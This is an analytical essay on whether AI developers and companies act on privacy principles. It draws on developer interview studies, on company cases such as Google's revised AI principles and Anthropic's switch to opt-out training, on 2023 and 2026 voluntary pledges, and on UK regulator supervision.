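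A developer's manager may influence decisions more than either the code or the training. In a 1982 experiment by Ford and colleagues, participants learned that their boss had made a serious error in a report, making a project look highly profitable when it would only break even. The boss wanted them to sign his version and destroy the correct figures. One group heard that the company's code did not cover such a situation, and the other that it granted amnesty to an employee who told the boss's superior the truth. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not really effective, but Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the result showed only that the manager had more influence.

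Which of the two readings is correct may not matter to the people whose data is at stake, because the instruction to use a dataset often comes from a developer's superiors. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, many ethical questions, such as whether a company should develop a particular tool at all, do not belong at the level of the individual developer. Developers can also face pressure without a direct order. In the survey *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 software workers who prioritized release deadlines reported that this interfered with ethical considerations.

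## What stops staff from acting on privacy principles

Developers can agree with a privacy principle and still not act on it. An engineer who wants to delete old chat logs may not know which models were trained on them, may have no time before the launch, or may need permission from a manager who wants to keep them. Most of what researchers know about such obstacles comes from interviews. Interviews work well for identifying obstacles, but they are a poor measure of how common those obstacles are, because interviewees may describe their own conduct too favorably and people who volunteer to talk about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Most of the studies also describe the industry before 2025.

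### Why staff work on privacy at all

The most detailed study of privacy is *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good* (Lee, Gao and colleagues, 2024). It draws on interviews with 35 people at 25 companies, mainly researchers, software engineers and designers, who had all done some privacy work on a consumer AI product, such as a chatbot or recommender system. Each interviewee picked one product and explained what privacy meant for it, why the team had worked on privacy, and what had helped or got in the way.

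Compliance was the most common motive. Of the 35, 19 mentioned either legal duties, such as the GDPR, or their company's own policies. Nine gave business reasons, such as standing out from competitors or calming worried clients, and five said they wanted to build AI responsibly. One engineer said their team did not do privacy work "by choice", because someone always enforced it.

Lee and colleagues do not include ethics codes in their list of motives. Codes may still have had some influence, because the compliance group includes people who had to pass an internal privacy review, and a company may have based its review on its code. In that case, the code's principles affected staff only because the company had built them into a review that staff could fail.

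Legal compliance also limited what staff did. Six interviewees described meeting legal requirements as a reason to do no more. When a lead designer asked for more in product meetings, colleagues said the product was already compliant. A technical lead said his team did not impose rules on itself in legal grey areas. Floridi proposed soft ethics for these areas, and a voluntary privacy principle has little purpose if teams do nothing there.

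An older and much smaller study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), found the same mixture in interviews with six people at five companies developing AI for uses such as healthcare, factories and vehicles. All six agreed that considering ethics was useful for their organisation, but all six answered "no" when asked whether their AI development practices took ethics into account. They may have underrated their practices, since most also described documenting decisions, checking training data or preparing for errors, which many ethics codes include. One interviewee avoided the word "ethics" at work because, they said, everyone understands it differently and can decide that it doesn't apply to them.

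Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that regulation forces developers to deal with ethical issues and makes them more aware of them, but the quotation they give supports only the first claim. A development lead at a healthcare company said that strict rules on quality and data made these things "a given", and that the team therefore thought about ethics even less. This may be fine for patients, who need the company to protect their records but don't particularly need its engineers to reflect on why. The lack of reflection becomes a problem when the company does something new that the rules don't cover.

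### Knowledge and tools

Some staff do not recognise the privacy risks specific to AI. When Lee and colleagues asked 35 people what privacy meant for a product, 14 talked about leaks and unauthorised access, and ten about linking data to a particular person. Only two raised the reuse of personal data for a new purpose without consent, which is one of the main privacy problems in AI development. Nobody discussed attacks that reconstruct training data from a finished model. The interviewers deliberately did not give people a list of risks, so some may have known about these attacks but not thought to mention them.

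Company training seems to have helped little. It came up in 18 of the interviews, often as a general course that staff had to take when they joined or once a year, and one engineer said it had provided "nothing but a general concept". Eleven people could consult privacy or legal experts, but they first had to notice that they had a question. A few had software that flagged risky code or asked them to confirm whether a query touched user data, but none of these tools was designed for AI. Four people found it hard to follow data through their own company, where information collected for one product might end up in a model for another.

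European developers appeared better informed in *We are not Future-ready* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews between June and August 2024 with 25 people who built AI systems or integrated them into products. Interviewees were shown a list of 19 protective measures, including differential privacy and federated learning, and recognised most of them. However, few could point to a real product that used the more advanced ones, and they mostly relied on anonymising or cleaning data. They said the advanced methods were expensive or slow, or made the product worse. Ordinary developers probably know less, since 24 of the 25 interviewees had a master's degree or a doctorate and all of them received the questions in advance.

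Even these developers disagreed about which privacy risks to fix first. When Klymenko and colleagues asked all 25 to rank five kinds of risk by urgency, they gave 23 different rankings. Seven put poor data management first and four put it last. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since a hospital and an advertising company face different risks. But many developers seemed to use their own rules of thumb, such as whether a similar incident had recently been in the news.

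Fourteen of the 25 developers hoped for better regulation, standards or guidelines, and one wanted clear advice on "what is okay, what is not okay". Google partly funded the research and employed three of the researchers, which is a reason for caution about their warning that regulating AI before the industry has agreed standards could be premature. It gives less reason to doubt the developers' request for clearer rules. *AI Ethics: An Empirical Study on the Views of Practitioners and Lawmakers* (2022), a survey of 99 people in twenty countries, found similar concerns. Respondents ranked privacy among the three most critical principles, and the most common challenges they reported were a lack of ethical knowledge, legal frameworks and bodies to monitor compliance.

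A better-written code could remove much of this obstacle. It could explain that models memorise personal data, state that consent to one use does not cover training a different model, and set a maximum period for keeping chat logs. Developers could then look up answers they now have to guess. But a code cannot reduce the resources that differential privacy requires, and somebody would still have to build tools that show engineers where a dataset came from.

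Knowing about privacy also doesn't help a developer much if the rest of the team has other goals. *Privy* (2025) describes a tool that helps people without privacy training identify the risks in an idea for an AI product and plan how to reduce them. Practitioners said using it made them more aware of privacy problems, but they also described the resistance that staff often meet when privacy work seems to conflict with the product team's goals.

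### Time and the cost of privacy

More people complained to Lee and colleagues about the drawbacks of protecting privacy than about any other obstacle. Nineteen of the 35 said it added engineering work, for example because they had to build a more complicated system when they could have reused another product's data. Seven said it could make a model less accurate by leaving it with less data or less detailed data. Nine put product features and user experience ahead of privacy. One software engineer said the team would not consider privacy until it knew users were having a good experience.

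Leaving privacy until late in development is risky for an AI product, because personal data is difficult to remove from a trained model. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Interviewees complained that product teams often consulted them only after training a model and shortly before the launch, when any serious change meant missing the deadline. They had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, because they could still influence what the team built.

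Many of these interviewees worked on fairness, so the study provides little evidence about privacy, but there is no obvious reason why a late privacy review would go better. The sample may also leave out some of the worst cases. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or company lawyers had advised them not to talk.

Reviews can start earlier where staff need approval to use the data. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between February and April 2021. Interviewees who worked with sensitive data said they got approval from a research ethics committee, which confirmed what they had to do to use it. Another said the team had to prepare clients for the extra effort that privacy impact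 assessments could involve. Clients sometimes insisted that their data stay on their own servers, and whether some projects went ahead depended on access to the data.

One CSIRO interviewee had chosen data that raised no privacy concerns because sensitive data was so difficult to work with. This was data minimisation in practice, though done for convenience. It suggests that an organisation can protect privacy by making personal data hard to obtain, without persuading every engineer that privacy matters.

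CSIRO also had Australia's AI ethics principles to draw on, but the interviews can't show how much these contributed. Sanderson and colleagues gave every participant a summary of the principles beforehand and built the conversation around them, so privacy was likely to come up, as it did in 17 of the 21 interviews. CSIRO is also a public research agency with an ethics committee, which makes it more like a hospital than a company preparing to launch a chatbot.

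A better code could help with timing by requiring a review before a team collects any data, as some detailed codes already do. It could also require managers to include the review in the schedule. But managers would have to give up a few weeks or some accuracy to do so, and whether they will depends on what the company rewards.

### Authority and incentives

Working on privacy may hurt staff members' careers. Seven of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed said their incentives discouraged privacy work. According to one technical lead, people who do this work properly finish fewer projects and get promoted more slowly than their peers. Five interviewees treated privacy as the job of another team, such as the lawyers. This division of labour is sensible as long as the lawyers know what the engineers are doing, but one engineer in this group reported not really looking at users' privacy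 at all.

Specialist ethics staff often lack the authority to make product teams act on privacy principles. The ones Ali and colleagues interviewed found most coworkers friendly, and many product teams said they wanted to help. But product managers controlled the time and money, and they were accountable for launch dates and targets such as revenue or monthly users. Ethics staff usually had to persuade people one at a time, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they had built, with one intern having three bosses in three months.

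Some interviewees also felt exposed. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company left because he expected to be the one who would have to blow the whistle if something went wrong near a launch, and he had no protection. Several interviewees thought that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds ran greater risks, and mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. A company can also dissolve the team, and in March 2023 news outlets reported that Microsoft had laid off one of its AI ethics teams. Such cuts remove people whose job was to object, though they don't show that a company treats personal data any worse afterwards.

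Engineers outside these teams have similar trouble. Between May and August 2022, Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people, mostly software engineers, about their ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them (*It's about power*, 2023). Privacy was the second most common concern, with 14 responses, after military uses with 17. The researchers sought people with concerns, so these numbers don't show how widespread such concerns are.

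One of the 21, an engineer, worked on an app for employees whose boss wanted to track their location at all times. Most of them had installed the app on their personal phones. The engineer proposed switching off tracking whenever someone left the work site. His manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the change because it was too much work. Since the manager already accepted the principle, stating it more clearly would not have helped. A rule against tracking outside the site might have, if the manager had been unable to waive it.

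A later and larger survey suggests that many developers recognise problems and carry on. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers, used by researchers from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. IT Brew also reports that most would turn a blind eye if work put them in a compromising position. The question about regret covered every kind of social impact, so it doesn't show how many of these projects involved personal data.

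Developers have good reasons to keep quiet. People told Widder and colleagues that they needed the job to support themselves or their families, and one pointed out that Indian engineers on American work visas who lose their jobs may have to leave the country if they don't find another quickly. Those with savings found it easier to object.

Similar problems occur where everyone shares a social purpose, so commercial pressure is not the whole explanation. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design or oversee AI systems against human trafficking, in police work, companies, research and support for survivors (*Beyond the principle-practice gap*, 2026). They found that interviewees often held genuine ethical commitments, but that their profession and institution affected which concerns they recognised as ethical problems and could act on. Some concerns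 led to changes in the system, while staff narrowed or postponed others.

Staff could easily overlook privacy when a decision that affects it looks purely technical. For example, some systems search online escort advertisements for signs of trafficking, but the same signs also appear in advertisements by people who do sex work by choice, so these systems may put those people under surveillance. The developer who picks the signs may see this as a question of accuracy, and nobody raises the privacy issue. A better-written code of ethics could help by stating that choosing what to infer about people is a privacy decision.

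Protecting privacy helped CSIRO's researchers get more data, because they depended on hospitals, companies and other partners for it. One researcher told Sanderson and colleagues that partners who don't trust the researchers won't collaborate, whether or not their worries are correct. A chatbot company usually has the opposite incentive, because it already has its users' conversations and loses training data if it respects their wishes.

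A company can write into its code that privacy counts towards promotion, but this means little unless managers promote people for it. One of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had been advised to get the chief executive to make ethics one of the company's main targets, alongside revenue or user numbers. That would probably do more than any improvement to the code's wording, but it would be a management decision, which an executive could reverse after a bad quarter.

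### Cases in which staff changed a product

Staff do sometimes succeed in acting on privacy principles. In the clearest case, reported by Lee and colleagues, a software engineer's team had considered using personal data for a purpose to which users had not consented. The rules were unclear, but the team dropped the idea because, in the engineer's words, "our morals won't let us do this". If the account is accurate, the team practised purpose limitation beyond what the law plainly required. The engineer did not credit a code of ethics. The team apparently had the power to decide for itself, so nobody had to take the matter to a manager with other priorities.

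The same engineer also complained that cautious colleagues could use privacy to block new ideas, because it is so hard to argue against. This is encouraging for defenders of codes, who hope that a written principle will give objectors something to cite. However, privacy's influence at that company seems to have come at least partly from the need to comply with privacy rules.

Other staff have succeeded by avoiding talk of ethics. A machine-learning researcher told Widder and colleagues he was worried that others might use his project on facial identification, which works out who is in a picture, for surveillance or in biased ways. He persuaded his managers to switch to facial verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person, by arguing that the team was too short of staff for the harder task. An ethics specialist interviewed by Ali and colleagues rarely used the words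 "ethics" or "fairness" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This approach works when privacy and the company's interests coincide, but it would not help an engineer who wants the company to give up data that improves the model.

Refusing to do the work can also succeed. An engineer on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him because he would not do it, and the managers reconsidered whether they needed the update. The engineer on the employee-tracking app resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. But other companies hired a replacement.

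Only one of the cases that Widder and colleagues describe involves somebody citing a code of ethics. An interviewee who had helped develop a job-matching app was concerned that nobody was vetting the employers properly, and quoted the organisation's code to senior managers, urging them to spend more on checks or slow down. The interviewee also reported that a director, after hearing an ethical concern, said that the aid sector was small and that the interviewee's career in it was more or less over. One case can't show that citing a code is useless, but the code evidently did not protect this interviewee.

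A more specific rule worked better at another company, where a policy that let anyone decline software projects for military use made it easier for staff to ask for different work. A privacy code could include a similar right to refuse, ban punishment of people who raise concerns, and name someone outside the product team who can stop a launch. These clauses would address who has authority, which most codes leave out. They would still work only if managers followed them, and a right to refuse may only move the work to a colleague with fewer scruples.

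Much of an engineer's leverage comes from being hard to replace. One developer told Widder and colleagues in 2022 that software developers could be stubborn about ethics because they could always find another job and the work would not get done without them. That is less certain now that AI tools write much of the code at some companies. A manager who can have a coding agent build a tracking feature has less reason to fear an engineer's resignation. Privacy rules will then have to guide the agent, through its instructions, as well as the engineer.

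## Whether companies keep their published commitments on privacy

Engineers can rely on a company's privacy principle only as long as the company keeps to it. We can compare what companies promised with what they later did, and ask whether a law, a lawsuit or bad publicity explains their conduct better than the promise does. The cases below are not typical, because few privacy principles are specific enough to break and outsiders seldom see training data. They may well make companies look more reliable than they are, since companies have more reason to keep promises that others can check.

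### Google's principles of 2018 and their revision

Google made two promises about privacy in its *AI Principles*, first published in June 2018 after staff protests over Project Maven. Under one of its seven objectives, "incorporate privacy design principles", Google said it would "give opportunity for notice and consent", encourage designs with privacy safeguards, and provide "appropriate transparency and control over the use of data". It also listed four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy, including technologies that gather or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".

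The first promise is very hard to break, because Google decides what is appropriate. The second looks firmer, but Google didn't name the norms it had in mind. The human rights group ARTICLE 19 also pointed out in *Google*, its critique of the principles, that companies often collect data for reasons other than surveillance, and law enforcers then demand access to it. If Google collected a phone's location history to improve its maps, and the police later asked who was near a demonstration, the clause on surveillance would not obviously apply.

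Google did some work to put the principles into practice. Its *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes training meant to help all staff apply them in their jobs. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, credit the company with making ethics reviews and impact assessments part of its pre-launch process. This is more than most companies can show, but it doesn't show what the reviewers decided about any particular dataset.

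In February 2025 Google replaced the whole text of its *AI Principles*. The new version has three headings, on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Its introduction mentions safeguarding users' privacy, and its only commitment on the subject is "promoting privacy and security, and respecting intellectual property rights". Google removed the commitments on notice, consent and control over data, along with the list of applications it would not pursue. That list had included surveillance only if it broke accepted norms. SiliconANGLE (2025) overstated the ban when it reported that the old policy ruled out AI tools for surveillance, but a critic could have argued that a given project was on the list. Under the new text, Google goes ahead where it thinks the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, so it could approve a surveillance system if it rated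 the benefits highly enough.

Google gave its reasons in a blog post, *Responsible AI*: AI had become a general-purpose technology, bodies such as the G7 had published common frameworks, and democracies needed to lead in a global competition and support national security. These reasons might explain why Google dropped the list, but not why it dropped notice and consent, which have little to do with geopolitics. Perhaps Google thought the clause redundant, since it has separate privacy policies and must obey data protection law anyway.

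Strictly speaking, Google didn't break its promise. It said in the 2018 text that the list "may evolve", and no law required Google to keep it. So the promise lasted more than six and a half years, until the company no longer wanted it. The known consequence was some bad press. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, noted that Google did not highlight the removal in its blog post but that many media outlets noticed it. Google did not restore the old wording after the coverage. A year later Google (2026) still described its work as guided by the revised principles, and ConductAtlas' *Promote privacy and security in AI* (2026), a record of companies' terms, shows the same one-line commitment on 24 September 2026.

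The revision's effect on the people whose data Google holds is harder to determine, because a company that withdraws a promise may go on behaving as before. A surveillance contract that Google refused under the old list and accepted under the new one would show that the revision changed its conduct, but companies seldom publish the contracts they turn down.

### Training on chatbot conversations

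The privacy policies of chatbot developers are more specific than their ethics codes. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. All six signed voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, which included a promise to work on "advancing privacy". All six appear to train their models on users' conversations by default.

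The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy doesn't discuss AI training. King and colleagues relied instead on a notice in Amazon's chatbot, Nova, that the company may use conversations to improve its AI models. More generally, a privacy policy shows what a company reserves the right to do, which may be more than it does. A policy can also omit some of the company's practices.

Training by default doesn't clearly break the promise to the White House, because almost anything could count as advancing privacy. But none of these companies applied the opt-in rule that the imagined chatbot company chose. King and colleagues stress that the default matters a lot because most people never change it. OpenAI's setting is labeled "Improve the model for everyone", which makes refusing feel a little selfish.

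The companies limit their use of personal data to different degrees. Microsoft says it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and other identifying details before training, excludes the contents of uploaded files, and doesn't train on signed-in users under 18. Google trains on teenagers' conversations only if they opt in. It keeps conversations for 18 months by default, or for three years if human reviewers have read them. In 2020, it also replaced indefinite storage of search queries with an 18-month default. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some conversations indefinitely. Users of OpenAI's and Microsoft's chatbots can opt out of training. King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out at Meta, and their text and summary table are inconsistent on whether Google offers one.

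Some of this restraint goes beyond what American law clearly requires. Even California's privacy law, the strictest of any state's, gives people rights over their data but doesn't forbid collecting it. Microsoft may therefore have left teenagers' conversations out partly because of a privacy principle, but it may also have feared a lawsuit about children or wanted the convenience of one set of rules that also satisfies European regulators. The policies don't show which of these reasons mattered.

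Business customers get much better privacy terms than consumers. OpenAI, for instance, excludes organisations' data from training unless they explicitly opt in. Companies can evidently build the control that consumers lack, and they provide it to customers who would otherwise take their money elsewhere. This suggests that bargaining power explains who gets privacy better than the wording of any principle, which would apply equally to both groups. However, companies may be able to exempt businesses only because they can train on consumers' data, so this doesn't prove that they could exempt everyone.

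Publicity can quickly lead a company to change its practices when outsiders can see the harm. OpenAI let search engines index conversations that users had shared with others, and some users were shocked to find theirs in Google's results. OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also made shared conversations available to search engines, with the user's name removed. Outsiders cannot search a training set in the same way, so harm there is harder for them to see.

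### Anthropic's change from opt-in to opt-out

A privacy policy is easier to enforce than an ethics code. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can require a company to disclose how it uses personal data and to abide by what it discloses. A company that wants to collect more data therefore has good reason to rewrite its policy first.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, rewrote its policy in 2025. Until that September, it promised to train on a user's conversations only if the user had "explicitly opted in". No general American law required this, and none of the other five developers offered it. It was the kind of commitment that defenders of codes hope for, because it was specific, went beyond the law and meant giving up data that the company's rivals were using.

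In August 2025 Anthropic announced new consumer terms. Wheeler (2025) compared them with the old ones in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* and found that Anthropic could now train on conversations unless users switched the setting off. The new policy also added device location to the data Anthropic collects automatically. Anthropic would keep conversations for five years if users allowed training, and for the existing limit of 30 days if they refused. The company said it would not use deleted conversations for future training, would filter or obscure sensitive data, and did not sell users' data to third parties.

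Anthropic announced the change about a month before it took effect and let users refuse, so it is unfair to call it a secret breach. But the old promise was valuable mainly because it protected people who did nothing, and the new terms removed that protection. Someone who clicked past the notice without reading it went from having their data kept out of training and stored for 30 days to having it used for training and stored for five years.

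Competition is the most obvious explanation. King and colleagues describe developers as competing for new sources of high-quality training data, and Anthropic had been holding back while its rivals did not. Its decision to copy them fits the earlier example of two rival chatbot companies, though that doesn't prove the company reasoned this way. The case also counts slightly against the claim that unenforced promises do nothing, because for about two years after Claude opened to the public, its users had a protection that no regulator had imposed.

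Some later changes protect privacy more, and others protect it less. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (March 2026) states that the company does not use "incognito" conversations to improve Claude, even when the user has allowed training. Under a listed exception, the company may use conversations it flags for safety review to train the models its safety staff use, whatever the user has chosen. When a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years. Clubic's *Anthropic change les règles pour Claude* (2026) reports that the privacy policy in force from 8 July mentions biometric data for the first time, and that the company would collect it only with consent.

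In November Anthropic relaxed its retention rules for Mythos and Fable, two of its most capable models, again giving businesses the better terms. Enterprise customers can now keep their prompts and the models' responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

### Face recognition at Meta and Microsoft

Companies have also given up features that analyse faces. Outsiders can check this kind of promise fairly easily, because customers notice when a feature is gone.

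In November 2021 Meta announced that it would switch off face recognition on Facebook, which had suggested whom to tag in photographs, and delete the face templates (numerical descriptions of faces) of more than a billion people. Meta made this change without an order from a regulator, even though more than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned the feature on.

Lawsuits explain Facebook's 2021 decision to delete its face recognition templates better than ethics does. Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent, and earlier that year a court had approved Facebook's $650 million settlement of such a suit. Keeping the templates would have invited more claims. Texas sued over the same feature in 2022, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. Meta attributed the 2021 decision to growing public concern and the lack of clear rules.

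Meta's announcement left open some future uses of face recognition, such as confirming someone's identity and preventing fraud. In October 2024, the company began testing it to catch scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts. Press reports in early 2026 described plans for smart glasses that could identify people. That would be a much bigger departure from the announcement, because strangers who walk past the wearer have not agreed to be identified.

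Microsoft is a better example of a company acting on its published principles. In June 2022 it began withdrawing features from Azure Face, a service that other companies build into their own products. The features were meant to infer a person's emotional state, gender, age and other attributes from a picture. Microsoft closed them to new customers immediately and gave existing customers about a year to stop using them. It also began requiring customers who wanted to identify faces to apply and describe their intended use. Microsoft said it was bringing the service into line with its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that turns its published AI principles into requirements for product teams. It gave privacy as one reason for withdrawing emotion recognition, along with the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are.

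This is persuasive partly because the company itself credits its code, and the change limited what customers could infer about people. The law did not yet require the change. The EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools took effect more than two and a half years later, and the European Commission's original 2021 proposal would mostly have required companies to tell people when they were using it. Amazon continued to sell a competing service that estimated emotions.

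Microsoft probably sacrificed little, however, because the feature it gave up was unreliable as well as intrusive, and researchers had criticised the accuracy of face analysis for years. The company may also have wanted to get ahead of the coming law. It kept the features for Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. Microsoft had published its principles, including privacy, in 2018, four years before this change, which supports the view that codes work slowly. By the time of the change, the company had turned the principles into rules that its product teams had to follow, and research on business codes suggests that such internal enforcement makes a difference. Even with these principles in place, Microsoft trained on consumers' conversations by default.

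### Having a commitment and showing evidence of it

Privacy principles are very common among companies. ConductAtlas counts provisions like Google's one-line commitment at 277 of 343 platforms. There is much less evidence that companies carry out these commitments, and the most systematic attempt to collect it covers the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023.

Seven companies signed the White House's AI commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Most of the eight commitments deal with testing, security and public reporting. Privacy appears in the seventh, which covers research into risks to society. In it, companies "commit generally" to several aims, including "advancing privacy". The White House set up no system to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the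 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored each company separately. They agreed on about 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple worst, with 13%. Ten of the 16 companies earned the point on the privacy question. Adobe, Anthropic, Inflection, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI did not.

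The evidence behind those ten points is mixed. Amazon and Google earned theirs for privacy research, IBM and Microsoft mainly for tools that help others protect privacy, Meta for publishing a privacy guide and enlarging its privacy teams, and Palantir for having a privacy engineering team and writing about its approach. This work may be worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the companies handled anyone's data differently. The evidence for perhaps three of the ten points comes closer to showing a change in practice. Apple had built a system to process AI requests privately, Salesforce had a product that reduces the personal information in prompts, and OpenAI described how it tries to minimise personal information in training.

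Wang and colleagues found no definition of a satisfactory advance in privacy in the commitments, so they gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also acted against privacy. They knew that this standard was low. The next table compares their privacy point with what King and colleagues found about conversations.

| Company | Privacy point, end of 2024 | Trains on conversations by default, 2025 | Keeps conversations indefinitely |
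|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Apparently | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | From September | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At the end of 2024, Anthropic was the only one of the six companies that asked consumers to opt in before it trained on their conversations, and it was also the only one without the privacy point. Apple, which came last overall, says it does not use its users' data to train its AI systems. A customer can therefore learn little from a high score about what will happen to her conversations, partly because the scores measure what companies publish, and a company that does the right thing without publishing it gets no credit. Apple also had only five months between signing the commitments and being scored.

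The scores don't show that the commitments changed how companies behave. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, companies signed partly because they were already doing much of what they promised. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what each company did beforehand. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report how their conduct changed.

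The seventh commitment also promised to empower trust and safety staff, which bears on privacy, but only Google and Inflection could show that they had done so. Google earned the point for its pre-launch reviews. Ethics staff at the other 14 companies may have had similar authority, but those companies published no convincing evidence of it. That is consistent with the interviews in which ethics staff described having to persuade product managers one at a time.

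Companies tend to be generous when judging whether they have kept their own commitments. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, but Wang and colleagues required more than public disclosure. Anthropic took a more useful approach by listing each of its voluntary commitments on a web page beside the action it has taken. Such a page doesn't prove that the company has done enough, but it gives outsiders specific claims to dispute.

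### The pledges of 2026

The newest American pledge is easier to check than the commitments of 2023, but it has less to do with privacy. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points centred on internal controls and independent audits. The companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from breaking into computer systems, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress.

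President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. On 3 December the White House's AI task force added deadlines. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. It is not known what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

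These promises are more definite than "advancing privacy" because a company either has an outside evaluator on January 1 or it doesn't. An independent audit could amount to enforcement if a bad result had consequences, but so far no one has announced any. A report that goes only to the company's own board would not help outsiders much.

As Duball describes them, however, none of the four points limits what personal data a company may collect, keep or use for training. A company could pass every audit while training on all its users' private conversations. The controls might protect privacy indirectly, since a model that breaks into a hospital's computers could expose patients' records. But the White House commitments of 2023 at least mentioned privacy, and Google's principles used to include more about it than they do now. The most prominent pledges now seem to focus more on keeping control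 of very capable models and less on privacy.

Trump also listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies he expects to deal with wrongdoers. Duball points out that the list leaves out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that can hold companies to their privacy policies.

The Joint Commitment has revived the argument about whether pledges delay laws. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. A law might therefore not have come any sooner without the pledge. The debate about regulation has continued. LaCasse notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have since published their own views on what regulation should look like,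 and that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has asked Congress to create a separate AI regulator.

The other pledge is British and much more general. The Dumfries House Principles take their name from a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran the confidential discussions that followed and published the ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) summarises their themes, which include AI that serves people and the environment, prudence with the most advanced systems, human accountability, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Neither the ten headings nor the announcement mentions privacy. Human dignity might cover it, but only if a company chose to read it that way.

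It is unclear which companies have promised to follow the principles. LaCasse refers to Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation says only that people from these companies and others, including Amazon, took part in developing the principles, which does not commit a company to following them. The foundation also says that it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) confirms that the principles are voluntary and carry no penalties.

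Thesis9 sees some value in a public statement that people could later quote back at the companies. That did not work when Google rewrote its own principles, which were more specific. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, offered a more practical next step. He said it was up to engineers to turn the principles into responsible practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life, and by testing and monitoring the system as it changes. Engineers could do this for privacy only after someone added a privacy principle.

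## Whether regulators change practice where codes do not

Unlike ethics codes, data protection regulators check companies from outside and can fine them or order them to stop using data. If codes fail because they lack enforcement, companies should change how they handle personal data once a regulator begins to scrutinize them.

### The UK regulator and ten AI developers

On 8 October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The changes listed in DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) are clearer information for the public, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards.

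The ICO had already said in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024) that developers had "no excuse" for not building data protection into their products from the start. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the ICO was also concerned at about that time that developers often ignored people's requests about their own data, and it warned that poor transparency could lead to enforcement.

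*ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) describes a programme the ICO set up in 2025 to supervise 11 companies, chosen by their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok, partly over sexualised images.

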